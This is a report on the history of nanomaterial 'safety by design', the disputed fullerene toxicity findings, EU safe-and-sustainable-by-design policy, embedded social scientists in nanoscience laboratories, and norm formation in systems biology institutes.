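Colvin called the approach "safety by design". *Making Nanomaterials Safer by Design?* (Schwarz-Plaschg, Kallhoff and Eisenberger, 2017) dates the phrase to about 2004 or 2005 and reports that chemists embraced it almost at once. Colvin remembered knowing it had worked when she presented the idea at the launch of a nanotechnology program at NIH and Smalley, who had hated the center's work on risk, loved it.

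The data behind the idea had barely changed, so the framing must have mattered a good deal. "Wow to Yuck?" had asked nanotechnologists to worry about their field. Safety by design gave them something to make, and safety no longer threatened their funding.

Toxicologists liked it much less. They asked how anyone would know that a material was safe, and suspected that engineers trying to make safe materials would conclude that they had succeeded. Colvin replied that toxicologists had an interest too, since their grants depended on finding harm. That is a fair point about motives, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know that a material was safe.

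Colvin believed the work had changed how other chemists behaved. By 2007, she said, some were promoting their own materials as safer than a rival's. She also said that NIH had stopped funding proposals to use quantum dots, tiny crystals that often contain cadmium, for imaging inside the body. Researchers in that field were responding with better coatings and cadmium-free versions. If she was right, safety research had reached level 3 well beyond Rice, but her account is the only evidence. She described carbon nanotube researchers as much more defensive. Few other large nanoscience centers took up safety in the same way.

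### What the new question left out

The cell study did not address exposure, and a material can only harm people who come into contact with it. Ausman said in the press release that a real risk assessment would have to consider how much of a substance people are exposed to, how it gets into the body and where it goes from there. In 2006, the chemistry magazine C&EN reported that people could already buy three face creams containing C60.

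Coatings also wear off. Oberdörster noted in the fish paper that other researchers had made quantum dots harmless to cells by coating them, but that half an hour in air or ultraviolet light made them extremely toxic. Conditions in a lake or a liver can change a particle's surface in ways its designer never intended. Toxicologists raised the same objection when Colvin became interested in computer models that predict toxicity from chemical structure. Drug companies had used such models with modest success, but the models oversimplified metabolism.

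Schwarz-Plaschg and colleagues conclude that safety is a relation between a material and whatever it comes into contact with, and that treating it as a property like thermal conductivity is misleading. They prefer the phrase "safer by design" because "safe" implies a degree of control that nobody has. Erik Reimhult, a contributor to the collection of papers they edited, argues that even measuring nanoparticles reliably is hard, partly because they tend to clump together until they are no longer nanoparticles.

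Schwarz-Plaschg and colleagues also object that a chemist who asks how to make a particle safe has usually already decided to make it. They suggest asking the public early whether they want what the product does, because if they don't, nobody needs to spend money assessing its risks. Safety by design gave chemists no reason to ask that question, though Colvin's center did not reject it.

### Whether the toxicity findings held up

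The fish result soon became doubtful. Oberdörster herself, working with Wiesner and his students, found that the clusters from Rice had trapped some of the solvent. She then made new suspensions by stirring buckyballs in water for days, which is closer to what might happen in a lake.

Henry, Menn and colleagues (2007) tested the solvent most carefully, in *Attributing Effects of Aqueous C60 Nano-Aggregates to Tetrahydrofuran Decomposition Products*. They kept zebrafish larvae for 72 hours in one of three preparations: buckyballs stirred into water without a solvent, buckyballs prepared with THF, and THF-treated water without buckyballs. The first had no effect on survival. The other two killed larvae and changed the activity of many of the same genes, including some that protect against oxidative damage.

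Henry and colleagues found no THF left in the water, but they did find substances that THF breaks down into. One of these, gamma-butyrolactone, killed half of the larvae at 47 parts per million when they tested it separately. The water that killed half of the larvae contained only an estimated 5 to 10 parts per million of gamma-butyrolactone, so it probably did not act alone. Other breakdown products may have contributed, or the buckyballs may have, since the THF preparation was about twice as deadly with them as without.

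The 2004 cell study has the same weakness, because its plain clusters also came from the THF method. The coated versions dissolve much more easily and presumably did not need THF, so some of the difference Colvin attributed to the surface may have come from the preparation.

Experiments on mammals were also reassuring about plain buckyballs. Gharbi and colleagues (2005) prepared C60 without solvents of this kind and found that it had no short-term toxicity in rodents and even protected rats' livers against a poison. Sayes and her colleagues then tested her earlier result in living animals. *Comparative pulmonary toxicity assessments of C60 water suspensions in rats* (2007) reported few differences between the versions in rats' lungs, unlike in cell cultures. This deserves particular weight because it went against the finding that had made her work known. The paper's abstract also put the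 earlier gap in cell cultures at three to four orders of magnitude, although Sayes and colleagues had previously reported about seven.

The hydroxyl coating has since lost its reputation for safety. The European Union's Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety (SCCS) assessed fullerenes, the family of carbon molecules that includes C60, for use in cosmetics. Its *Opinion on Fullerenes, Hydroxylated Fullerenes and hydrated forms of Hydroxylated Fullerenes (nano)* (2023) concluded that the evidence was too weak to exclude genetic damage or cancer for any of them. According to an excerpt published by SpecialChem, the committee also judged that the hydrated hydroxylated forms, close relatives of the version that came out best in 2004, do damage genes and are not safe in cosmetics. A substance can leave cells alive for 48 hours and still damage their DNA, so the two results don't strictly conflict,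 but they show how much a ranking depends on the kind of harm being measured.

Plain buckyballs may also be toxic. The review *Toxicity studies of fullerenes and derivatives* describes them as harmless in the dark but potentially very toxic in light, when they turn oxygen into a reactive form. In 2013, *Intraperitoneal Exposure to Nano/Microparticles of Fullerene (C60) Increases Acetylcholinesterase Activity* again reported damage to fats in the brain, in adult zebrafish injected with C60. The paper called the question "still a debatable issue".

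Colvin's question held up rather well, although the early numbers did not. Researchers on every side of the dispute came to ask which buckyball was tested, how it was prepared, and what it did to which organism. They also had to account for light, time and whole living organisms, which the 2004 cell study had left out.

### From Rice to European policy

NSF's funding for the Rice center was due to end in 2011, and by then safety by design had found a larger audience in Europe. Schwarz-Plaschg and colleagues counted almost a dozen EU-funded nanosafety projects that had used the phrase by 2017. They call the phrase a buzzword that united academics, companies and officials around the goal of "getting EU funding". Only three of the projects had examined the concept in any depth. Those three treated it as a way to assess risks from production through use to disposal, which meant considering exposure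 again. But they justified it largely by its benefits to European companies, and Schwarz-Plaschg and colleagues worry that officials could use it to delay regulation.

The idea then spread from nanomaterials to chemicals in general. In 2022, the European Commission recommended a framework for "safe and sustainable by design" chemicals and materials, which its Joint Research Centre had drawn up. After companies and researchers tested it, the Joint Research Centre published a revised version in December 2025, according to IVL's *The revised SSbD Framework has been published* (2025). The Commission adopted the revision on March 6, 2026.

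Rice deserves only part of the credit for this. Schwarz-Plaschg and colleagues trace the nanotechnology version of the idea mainly to Colvin's center, but engineers and chemists had older traditions, such as green chemistry and inherent safety. The Commission's stated reasons are its chemicals strategy, public worry about harmful substances, and the competitiveness of European industry.

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on revising the European assessment framework* (2026) covers much of what the Rice experiments omitted. Users of the framework first define what they are studying and consult others involved in the material's life cycle. They then assess its effects on health and the environment from production onward, and repeat the assessment as they learn more. The revised version adds social and economic effects, and offers simpler methods for small companies and for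 early research, when there is little data.

The framework is voluntary, and the recommendation creates no new legal duties. The framework may still gain some influence, because the Commission intends to keep promoting it in EU-funded research. Also, under the EU's binding regulation on product design, performance requirements should take safe-and-sustainable-by-design criteria into account.

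## What did social scientists achieve inside nanoscience laboratories?

Vicki Colvin began studying toxicity at Rice without an ethics or safety unit leading her to it. Researchers linked to the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University wanted such changes to depend less on luck, so they placed social scientists and philosophers in laboratories to question scientists as they worked. These visitors changed some laboratory habits and perhaps a few experiments, but there is little sign that they changed what any nanoscience center chose to study. At Cornell University, a social scientist who spent three years in a nanotechnology facility concluded that her job was to leave its work undisturbed.

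### Real-time technology assessment

Researchers in technology assessment try to anticipate how a new technology will affect society. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1974 until 1995. In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) objected that these researchers mostly advised society on how to respond to technologies and had little contact with the laboratories that made them. They thought research on ethical, legal and social implications had a similar weakness.

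They proposed that social scientists work alongside natural scientists from the start. The idea was not new. A 1947 federal report by the economist John Steelman had cited a similar suggestion, and in the 1980s and 1990s Dutch researchers had developed "constructive" technology assessment, which feeds concerns about a technology back into its design. Guston and Sarewitz added more historical research and continuous tracking of public opinion. Their plan had four parts:

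1. Case studies of earlier technologies. Researchers might compare artificial cells with organ transplants, or with genetically modified organisms, to anticipate how people would react to them.
2. Maps of current research, drawn from publications and interviews, to show who is working on what.
3. Communication and early warning. Surveys and studies of media coverage track what people hope for and fear. For example, some chemists imagined releasing tiny crystals into the air to capture pollution. A survey could find out whether people feared breathing them in before anyone had made a product.
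4. Assessment and choice. Scientists and members of the public discuss possible futures for a line of research, and social scientists record what the scientists do next.

Guston and Sarewitz accepted that nobody can predict what a technology will do, but argued that good decisions don't require a forecast. Building codes reduce hurricane damage even though nobody can predict a particular hurricane far in advance. A society can make small decisions and adjust them, provided that someone monitors the results.

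In the fourth part, social scientists would write a scenario for where a laboratory's work might lead. The laboratory's scientists would discuss it with members of the public, who would help to produce alternatives. The prediction was that the scientists might then choose different questions or applications, and the project would document it if one of the alternatives came about instead. Guston and Sarewitz called this prediction a testable hypothesis, but the test would be weak without similar laboratories that held no such discussions, since scientists often abandon a plan for technical reasons.

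Guston's center in Arizona, CNS-ASU, turned the plan into four research programs. According to CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period September 15, 2011 to September 14, 2012* (2012), the first analyzed papers and patents, the second surveyed the public and scientists, and the third ran discussions of future scenarios. The fourth used observation and other methods to assess whether the center made its scientific collaborators more reflective about their work. Historical case studies no longer had a program of their own.

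### Erik Fisher's method

Erik Fisher wanted to influence research "midstream", while scientists are still choosing materials and procedures. He spent 33 months developing his method in an engineering laboratory, where a researcher switched compounds after one of their conversations.

In this method, a social scientist or philosopher joins the laboratory, watches the work and meets regularly with individual researchers. The visitor asks what decision the researcher is making, what considerations bear on it and what the alternatives are, and they write a description of the decision together. The visitor later reports observations back to the researcher or the whole group, and watches what happens next. Visitors are not supposed to present themselves as more ethical than their hosts.

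*Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* applies the method to a later field and describes three stages of change. At first, assumptions about society shape the research without anyone noticing. Then the researcher becomes aware of them. Finally, the researcher may deliberately do something differently. Awareness is much easier to produce than deliberate change, and a visitor who records only conversations cannot tell whether that change will follow.

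Fisher then led a larger program, Socio-Technical Integration Research, to test whether shorter stays would work in other laboratories. The program planned 20 laboratory studies in ten countries (Fisher and Guston 2012, *STIR*). Ten doctoral students each joined two laboratories in similar fields, usually in different countries. The last study had only begun in December 2011, a month before the date of Fisher and Guston's account.

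The pairs helped the students compare laboratories in different places. But both laboratories in each pair had a visitor, so the students could not use either to learn what would have happened without one.

Many researchers at first denied that they made decisions. One laboratory director told Shannon Conley, a political scientist, "We don't really make decisions around here." Another participant in the same study later said, after finishing one of the exercises, "I guess this really is a decision!" In another laboratory, a researcher insisted that there was no politics in his work, then looked again at a diagram he had drawn of his project and started pointing out where the politics was. According to Fisher and Guston, researchers often began to talk this way only after several weeks of observation and discussion. On their own, such conversations count only as discussion, which is level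 6 on the scale of influence.

### The decision about nanomaterial waste

Bastien Miorin, a political science master's student associated with the program, recorded one of the clearest changes in practice. He was working in an environmental engineering laboratory in the United States, where a researcher had been throwing nanomaterials away with ordinary municipal waste.

Miorin discussed this practice with the researcher, who called the conversation "a waste of time". It seemed to slow his research without any clear benefit, and he dismissed the idea that the public might be concerned. But soon afterward he stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste and called a laboratory meeting to decide whether the group should treat them as hazardous.

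The group could not settle the question. The researcher and Miorin then argued that such conversations were useful even when they changed nothing immediately, because they could reveal gaps in policy that only people doing the laboratory work would notice. Miorin also had to rethink his understanding of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it.

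This is level 4, a change in a rule of conduct. Miorin's influence is quite plausible, since the researcher had not wanted to have the conversation and reversed himself soon after it. The outcome was less impressive, because the researcher stopped doing something that looked risky but his colleagues still did not know what they should do instead. An expert on waste regulation might have been more help then than a political scientist, though nobody had thought to ask for one before Miorin raised the subject.

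### What changed in other laboratories

Daan Schuurbiers, a doctoral student from the Netherlands, gave a talk that raised critical questions about a laboratory's safety and ethics practices. It set off a heated debate, and several people started wearing lab coats again. One of them told Schuurbiers that he had already been thinking about wearing his, although he expected it to seem odd. The talk seems to have given him a reason to do it.

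Conley's first laboratory started a newsletter for patients after she led a group discussion on responsible innovation. She also learned a common method for copying DNA, and in her second laboratory she helped at least one scientist get better results. That help was useful to the scientist and helped build trust, but it hardly counts as the kind of influence an ethics unit is meant to have.

Paul Ellwood, a management student, reported the clearest change to an experiment. A researcher studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates had found none after the wet part of the cycle, so he turned to the dry part, where the results were much more revealing. The change had come up during one of the researcher's sessions with Ellwood. The change would be level 3, because it altered the study's design and could affect what people learn about their exposure to nanoparticles.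 But a researcher who gets no result from one experiment will usually try another, so Ellwood may only have recorded a decision that the researcher would have made anyway.

Schuurbiers also asked whether the changes lasted, a question the other cases leave open. A year and a half after one of his studies, the laboratory's director told him that some changes had "stuck" and others had not. The director thought they lasted only when they were related to the graduate student's own research motivations. This is one person's opinion, but he had no obvious reason to play down a project he had hosted, and the genome project followed a similar pattern. It kept daily data release, which helped its scientists, but gave up the mosaic of donors that had slowed them down.

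Fisher and Guston say that researchers generally found the changes productive. Nine of the researchers, including five directors of laboratories or institutes, traveled to Washington to present the work with the social scientists they had hosted. Most came thousands of miles, which suggests that they valued the collaboration. However, the laboratories had agreed to take part, and Fisher and Guston were reporting to the agency that funded them. Their description of the changes as "proofs of concept" is fair, because they give several examples of what can happen but don't say how many of the 20 laboratories changed a material or a method.

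### How the Arizona center assessed itself

Alecia Radatz and colleagues assessed the Arizona center as a whole in a 2017 working paper and a version published in 2019. Some of them, including Fisher, had run the center or its programs. They knew whom to ask and what the center had tried to do, but they also had an interest in finding that it had worked.

*Research Network Emergence* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) describes the assessment's design and some of its results. In April and May 2013, the assessors sent a survey to all 798 people in the center's database, which included anyone who had attended a meeting or event. They received 440 responses, a rate of 55 percent. (The paper gives the rate as 51.3 percent, which does not match its own figures.) The assessors also interviewed 80 of the respondents who had been active in the center for more than a year, including its research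 leaders, former students, entrepreneurs and policymakers.

Most survey respondents said the center's concepts had influenced people more than its methods had. Many recognized the term "real-time technology assessment", and respondents said they had used such ideas in research, teaching, other professional work and communication with the public. Concepts are easier to pick up at a workshop than research methods, and many of the social scientists already had their own methods. Some European scholars did not find the concepts especially new, but valued the center as evidence that ideas from their field could work on a large scale.

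An environmental scientist said in an interview that their group had framed a paper on nanoparticles around consumer products that children were likely to eat, because this made the results more relevant to society. If the center influenced the choice of products, the effect was at level 2 or 3. But the scientist began the explanation with "I don't know if it's CNS", and the paper did not cite the center's work.

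That hesitation is warranted, because the assessment relied on what people who had already come to the center thought had influenced them. It had no comparison group of similar nanoscientists who had stayed away, and the interviews drew on the most committed participants. People can also use a phrase like "anticipatory governance", the center's name for its general approach, without changing what they do in the lab.

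### The network of social scientists

Youtie and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether the center had helped create a network of people who study nanotechnology and society. Jan Youtie co-led the center, Fisher was also an author, and the center's grant paid for the study. But most of the evidence came from publication databases, which depend less on people's memories and loyalties.

Youtie and colleagues collected 1,760 social science publications on nanotechnology published between 1990 and March 2013, and linked 292 publications to the center. The center's members and affiliates had written papers with coauthors in 29 US states and 22 countries. Youtie and colleagues then mapped the 467 authors who had at least two publications. The center's senior members made up only 3 percent of these authors but averaged 7.3 coauthors on the map, compared with 2.0 for authors unconnected to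 the center. The senior members also linked groups that would otherwise have had little contact.

Still, only 40 percent of the authors belonged to a connected group. Youtie and colleagues call the field "a loose configuration of investigators" and acknowledge that the center may have looked central because it was large and well funded. They lacked equally detailed information about the other national center, in Santa Barbara.

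Their citation figures are harder to interpret. By their count, the center produced a little over 10 percent of the publications and received 14 percent of the citations, so its papers were cited more than average. But 292 out of 1,760 publications is nearly 17 percent, which would mean its papers were cited less than average. The figures can both be right only if many of the 292 were outside the main collection. The study also did not exclude self-citations.

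About 35 percent of the citations to the center's articles came from papers in the physical and biological sciences. This suggests that scientists knew of the work, though a citation can reflect anything from a changed research plan to a passing mention in an introduction. The network was an achievement for social science and gave later programs people trained to work with scientists, but it is not evidence that those people influenced the scientists.

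### Ana Viseu at the Cornell NanoScale Facility

The Cornell NanoScale Facility is more a workshop than a research group. Its staff of about 30 helped visiting researchers make very small structures in a cleanroom with more than $100 million of equipment. In 2003, the National Science Foundation requested proposals for a national network of such facilities and asked applicants how they would address social and ethical issues. Cornell promised to embed social scientists in the network, and its proposal won. Ana Viseu, who was finishing a doctorate in the social study of science, became the embedded social scientist at Cornell in 2004 and stayed until 2007.

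In *Caring for nanotechnology?*, Viseu (2015) recalls that the director asked at her interview whether it was too early to study nanotechnology's social implications, then asked her to name them. She replied that nobody could name them without studying the field first. She came away thinking that hiring someone like her had not been the director's idea.

Viseu hoped to study how the facility worked and to develop new ways of doing research with its staff, but her duties also included attending weekly staff meetings, leading visits to the cleanroom, helping to organize events and recording interviews for the facility's history. She was also required to build a web portal with a database of publications on social and ethical issues. She objected that other groups were already making better ones, but the facility refused to drop it. The facility's reports to its funder always made the portal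 the main item about her work, perhaps because an evaluator could see how big it was.

Her colleagues introduced her as the "ethics coordinator", although she told them that she was not an ethicist and did not intend to judge their work. She spent her first night in the cleanroom learning to make nanostructures, and the next day people were friendlier and complimented her on how careful she had been. Then she learned that the director planned to report her training as public outreach. The director also told her that about 95 percent of the budget went to infrastructure, and "that's why there's only one of you and not 5 of you."

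Three incidents show how little authority she had:

- Viseu and her adviser sent 81 undergraduates two readings about the social side of science. The director came to her desk to say that he disliked them and that the students would too. He compared them to math lessons that teach theory instead of teaching that two plus two equals four.
- The staff were planning training videos to prevent accidents in the cleanroom. Viseu suggested asking users which machines gave them trouble. After a silence, someone said there were many problems with that, and the manager offered to consider asking users who were "accommodating". These were presumably the people least likely to have the problems she wanted to hear about.
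- She gave a talk based on her observations of the facility. At the next staff meeting, the director remarked that she was writing things down and that people should be careful what they said around her.

Shortly before Viseu left, the facility and the program officer at the National Science Foundation both refused to give her a copy of the proposal that had created her job. But the facility's managers asked her to stay another six months, so they were apparently not unhappy with her work.

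### Why she called herself a caretaker

Viseu concluded that the facility wanted social scientists to care for nanotechnology "by keeping it undisturbed". Social scientists could reassure the public, maintain a database and show the funder that the facility took ethics seriously. If they questioned how the staff worked, they became critics or possible informers. She compares this to care work, which people often expect women to do and do not value highly. She was young, untenured and usually the only social scientist in the room.

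Viseu's account has limits because she is describing her own job about eight years after leaving it, and the director might remember those conversations differently. She also wanted something that the facility had not clearly agreed to provide. The director wanted a list of ethical issues, but Viseu thought a list would encourage researchers to tick the boxes and forget about the issues. She may have been right, but a busy engineer could reasonably wonder what to do when told that the issues had yet to emerge.

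Viseu's account is still valuable evidence because failures of this kind are rarely published. She says that other embedded researchers, mostly women, told her similar stories at conferences. One anthropologist received so many worried emails from social scientists in such jobs that he started a database of their names. If people mainly publish the successes, the published record will make embedded social science look more successful than it has been.

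### What separated the successes from the failure

The most important difference was probably that Fisher's students asked about decisions that someone present could make. The researcher with the nanomaterial waste could stop throwing it in the trash without anyone's permission. Viseu's facility mainly served outside users, who had usually decided what to study before they arrived. She had no regular part in those decisions, and the only decisions that came with her own job were about the contents of a website.

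A small, local question helps, but it was not enough at Cornell. The training videos were about as small and local a topic as lab coats, and Viseu's suggestion to talk to users might have made the cleanroom safer. But the suggestion implied that the staff did not know their users well enough, a whole staff meeting had to accept it, and Viseu had no ally to speak up for her.

The hosts differed too. Laboratory directors had invited Fisher's students in, while Viseu's post was created partly because of a funder's requirement. Miorin's case shows that an individual researcher did not need to be enthusiastic if the laboratory was willing to talk. Fisher's students also belonged to a group that met regularly, and they could return to their universities. Viseu was on the facility's payroll, which made it awkward for her to study the people who paid her.

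These differences would all push the results in the same direction, so the cases cannot show which one mattered most. Fisher's program and Viseu also judged success by different standards. Fisher's program counted a lab coat or a newsletter as a success, and by that measure Viseu had a few successes too. She wrote an introduction to the website arguing that nobody could list nanotechnology's ethical issues in advance, and it stayed online for years after she left. But she judged herself against a much more ambitious goal, which was to create a new way for social and natural scientists to produce knowledge together.

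### Whether any center changed its agenda

Federica Lucivero, a philosopher, came closest to changing a research agenda. While working with a US laboratory, she told the group that it was using two contradictory visions to justify its long-term research. The director acknowledged a possible tension and suggested that it might soon be time to reconsider the agenda. Fisher and Guston do not report that the group did so. Any change would have been to the agenda of one laboratory, not a whole center.

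None of the other cases went that far. The embedded researchers affected waste, clothing, a newsletter and possibly the design of a few studies, but no nanoscience center is known to have dropped, added or reordered a line of research because of them. The Arizona center did not claim to have changed what scientists study. Its 2012 report lists among its achievements that working with social scientists can lead to "more reflexive decisions", which concerns how scientists decide.

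Viseu wanted embedded social scientists to work in teams, control their own activities and answer to reviewers from their own field, with funding their hosts did not control. Failing that, she favored separate grants modeled on the genome project's ethics program, which she thought had at least paid for important criticism. In an afterword three years later, she also argued for "collaborative dissent", in which partners keep their different goals and treat disagreement as a useful result. These arrangements would make it safer to criticize a center but would not give the critics a vote on its research plan.

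## How did systems biology institutes form their norms, and what part did ethics play?

Systems biology spread during the same years as nanoscience and also needed people from distant disciplines to work together. Its institutes hired physicists, computer scientists and engineers as well as biologists, and these researchers disagreed about what counts as good biology. The institutes' leaders thought hard about how to get the researchers to cooperate, but there is little sign that they funded ethics research. Systems biology is a useful, though partial, comparison for the genome project and the nanoscience centers because it shows some of the norms that scientists adopt when no ethics unit presses for them.

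### What systems biologists do

Systems biologists measure many parts of a cell or organism at once and model how those parts interact. *Systems Biology* (2007), by the Academy of Medical Sciences and the Royal Academy of Engineering, describes the work as a cycle. Researchers build a mathematical model from existing data, use it to predict how the system will behave, test the prediction in the laboratory and revise the model.

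Molecular biologists more often study one gene or protein. In *Calculating Life?*, the sociologists Calvert and Fujimura (2011) quote a computer scientist who summed up the field's usual career strategy as "one gene one PhD". By contrast, the biologist Leroy Hood and his colleagues published a study in 2001 in which they systematically disturbed the network yeast uses to process the sugar galactose, and measured both genes and proteins. In *Lessons Learned as President of the Institute for Systems Biology (2000–2018)*, Hood (2018) calls this the first use of a systems approach to explain a biological mechanism.

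Biologists had tried to apply systems theory in the 1950s, but their models were too abstract to help with specific problems. By the late 1990s, genome sequencing had given them far more data, and computers could handle it. One biologist told Calvert and Fujimura that systems biology grew out of fright at "having all the pieces and still not knowing how biology works", and another called it "physiology with advertising".

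The name caught on quickly. A search of a medical database found fewer than 10 papers on systems biology in 2000 and nearly 700 in early 2006. The field's boundaries have stayed loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Systems and Synthetic Biology* describes systems biology and synthetic biology, which designs living systems, as a wide range of interdisciplinary hybrids.

### The Seattle institute

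Hood had helped develop the automated DNA sequencer and had run a cross-disciplinary department at the University of Washington for eight years. He decided that a large state university was too complicated a place to combine biology, technology and computing. He resigned in December 1999 and opened the Institute for Systems Biology, an independent nonprofit in Seattle, in mid-2000. His co-founders were Alan Aderem, an immunologist, and Ruedi Aebersold, a protein chemist. According to Bioprocess Online's *New Institute for Systems Biology to Open in Seattle* (1999), Hood wanted to combine the flexibility of a company with academia's freedom from short-term profit.

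The institute needed about $20 million to start. Hood had planned to ask rich friends, but many had just lost money in an economic downturn, and several doubted that systems biology was a sound basis for an institute. He and his wife, Valerie Logan, put in their own money, and the drug company Merck gave $4 million. Bill Gates and the venture capitalist Bill Bowes later gave almost $30 million between them.

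Private gifts let Hood start without persuading a university or a review panel, but the institute did not rely mainly on them for long. The Institute for Systems Biology reports receiving over $575 million in grants and contracts and over $109 million in gifts, so gifts make up about 16 percent of the combined total. When the budget passed $50 million a year, the journalist Luke Timmerman attributed its growth largely to grants.

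Some of this money came with demanding terms. Luxembourg paid $100 million between 2008 and 2013, after Hood's similar proposals had failed in Israel, Ireland, Korea and Alberta. In return, the institute had to recruit a director for a new biomedical center in Luxembourg, help hire its faculty and train 11 postdoctoral researchers. It also had to invent about ten technologies and research strategies.

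### The British centers and SystemsX.ch

In Britain, universities competed for public grants. The main funder was the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), and its engineering counterpart paid about a sixth of the total. BBSRC's brochure *Systems biology* lists £20 million in 2005 for centers at Imperial College London, Newcastle and Manchester, and £27 million in 2006 for Edinburgh, Oxford and Nottingham. Each center had a biological theme, such as aging at Newcastle and plant root growth at Nottingham.

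The universities also had to contribute. Imperial College London's *Centre for Integrative Systems Biology (CISBIC)* reports that the council provided £6 million for its center and the college provided £1 million. The funders expected the universities to take over the costs after five years. A British center therefore had to satisfy the research council first and its own university later, while Hood had to keep finding new sponsors.

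Switzerland created a national program instead. The federal government proposed it in 2007, and *Swiss launch systems biology initiative*, from the European Union's research news service CORDIS, put its budget at 400 million Swiss francs over four years. Vonder Mühll's *SystemsX.ch* reports 220 million francs from the government since 2008. The larger figure may include contributions from the program's partners, among them eight universities, three research institutions and industry.

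SystemsX.ch funded about 250 projects and more than 400 research groups. Its main obligations were to get institutions to work together and to train people, and almost half of the projects were for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. It ended in December 2018. *Systems Biology*, published by the Swiss life sciences society LS2, reports that the program trained over 1,000 young scientists and lists the interdisciplinary community it built among its main achievements.

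### Laboratories without walls

The founders believed that research would change only if its organization changed too. A biologist told Calvert and Fujimura that the "development of systems biology depends on the sociology", meaning that somebody had to create a setting where different kinds of experts could work as a team. Many institutes left out the walls between laboratories and added indoor "streets" and social areas so that experimental and computational researchers would run into each other.

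Such buildings were hard to get. One British biologist described setting up a large center as "an enormous struggle" against colleagues who had an interest in keeping things as they were. In Seattle, part of a federal grant that ran from 2006 to 2017 paid for activities meant to create a common culture, and Hood credits the grant with providing "the glue" between research groups.

Working in the same building did not necessarily give people a shared identity. *Systems biology, interdisciplinarity and disciplinary identity* (Calvert, 2010) describes a discussion at a leading US institute where Calvert asked more than 40 people to raise a hand if they considered themselves systems biologists. At first nobody did. Someone joked that being a systems biologist was an emergent property, one that belongs to a whole system but to none of its parts. A few senior scientists then volunteered. Junior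 scientists were generally happier to use the label, but not in front of their senior colleagues.

### What a model is for

The main conflict was between modelers, who work with mathematics and computers, and experimenters, who work at the laboratory bench. Calvert and Fujimura studied it through long stays in laboratories and more than 50 interviews in the United States, Britain and Japan. They interviewed only people who worked in systems biology, so molecular biologists outside the field did not get to answer its criticisms of them.

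Some of the scientists wanted biology to become more like physics. A former physicist was looking for "equivalent laws and theoretical structures in biology", and others hoped that a good enough model would make life calculable. They saw a model as a step toward general principles. An engineer remarked that biologists were far more interested in the outliers.

People's training did not fully determine which side they took. One of the strongest critics of the search for laws was a computer scientist, who thought biology suited the naturalist better than the mathematician. He compared understanding an organism to mapping a continent, where the detail and variety of the terrain matter most. Calvert and Fujimura also met biologists who wanted order and physicists who loved the messy details.

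Drug companies had a more practical use for models. Pfizer was developing gemcabene, a drug that would have to be taken with a statin to lower blood fats enough to sell. The company used a model to compare this combination with a statin plus ezetimibe, an existing drug, and found that gemcabene offered no advantage. The result contributed to a quick decision to stop development, which saved an estimated £0.8 million to £1.6 million. A model like this can be useful even if it reveals no law of nature and leaves out most of the biology.

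### What counts as validation

Modelers and experimenters also disagreed about when to believe a model. A computer scientist said that physicists would produce a model that matched existing data, but biologists would be unimpressed because it "predicted" what they already knew. Many biologists wanted a new experiment before they accepted a result. Another computer scientist complained that, by the traditional standard, work done without "a test tube and a Bunsen burner" was not science.

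The biologists had good reason to be cautious. A large model contains many rates that researchers have to estimate from data, and sometimes they must also infer the structure of the network. With so much to adjust, a model can fit old data and still be wrong, so predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has done yet is a harder test than fitting existing results.

But the modelers were right that intuition is unreliable in complicated systems. The Academy of Medical Sciences and the Royal Academy of Engineering give the example of the heart, whose contractions affect its own electrical behavior. Models of this process gave unexpected results, which determined what the experimenters studied next.

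A related dispute was over whether research should start with a hypothesis. Systems biologists often collect a large amount of data first and look for patterns afterward. Critics called this a "fishing expedition", and systems biologists said this criticism made grants and publications harder to get. One of them replied that it was reasonable to fish in a pond known to contain a good fish. Many laboratories did both hypothesis-driven and data-first work, so the dispute was partly about which kind reviewers would respect.

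### Who gets credit

The two groups also had unflattering views of each other's work. Calvert's US interviewees recommended a magazine article in which biologists saw computer experts as "keyboard jockeys" and computer experts saw biologists as lab technicians. A side that only provides a service has a weak claim to credit for the discovery. When Calvert asked whether he was working for the biologists, one mathematician said he was working for the biological problem.

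In the life sciences, the order of names on a paper shows how much each person contributed, and people near the front benefit most when they apply for jobs. A systems biology paper may depend equally on a modeler and an experimenter, but only one of them can come first. The two academies suggested following particle physicists, who publish with tens of authors and care little about the order.

Promotion was a larger obstacle. Britain's national assessment of university research judged work by discipline, and projects that crossed disciplines were hard to grade. None of the universities that answered the academies' questions described a promotion procedure designed for interdisciplinary research, though a few, such as Newcastle, mentioned measures for interdisciplinary staff.

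Working across disciplines was easier for senior scientists than for young researchers. The head of one British institute told Calvert that with 50 papers he could present himself as a chemist, a biologist or, "at a pinch", a computer scientist. A young researcher with three papers did not have that choice. Learning a second discipline also delayed the publications that young researchers needed to get a first permanent job.

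### How a mathematician took up experiments

The experience of one of Calvert's British interviewees shows how a collaboration could change the people in it. He specialized in mathematical imaging techniques and worked with biologists, though they did not always understand one another. A biologist once complained to him about modelers' acronyms. This astonished the modelers, because molecular biology papers are full of acronyms.

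In his first interview with Calvert, one modeler called himself "dry", the field's word for someone who works on a computer rather than at the bench. Two years later, he had started to do a few "wet" experiments. He had picked up the skills over years of working with biologists, without being retrained, and he could now see for himself how experimenters produced the data he modeled.

Calvert does not record what his biologist colleagues changed in return. Other adjustments were smaller than learning to do experiments. Elsewhere, a biologist discovered that computer scientists in his group never read his emails because they deleted any written in capitals. Many scientists also learned to use some of each other's technical terms.

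The modelers may have had to adjust more because they were joining the biologists' field. The head of one institute said a mathematician who joined had to be happy to be some "sort of biologist". In one British group, people trained in mathematics and computing were more willing than the biologists to call themselves systems biologists. A mathematician suggested that the biologists had always worked in their own laboratories and felt that little had changed.

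Still, the biologists had a reason to put up with the friction, because they could not make sense of their data without the modelers. The engineers at Cornell's nanotechnology facility had no such reason to accommodate the social scientist there, because they could do their work without her.

### Ethics in the founding documents

The two academies surveyed systems biology across Britain and made detailed recommendations on funding, leadership, careers and teaching, but their report has no section on ethics or social research. The word "ethical" appears only in the title of a work they cite. BBSRC's brochure describes the six centers, their technologies and their targets, but no ethics research. In his account of 17 years as president, Hood mentions ethics in one sentence, where he writes that large projects often involve "ethical and regulatory issues".

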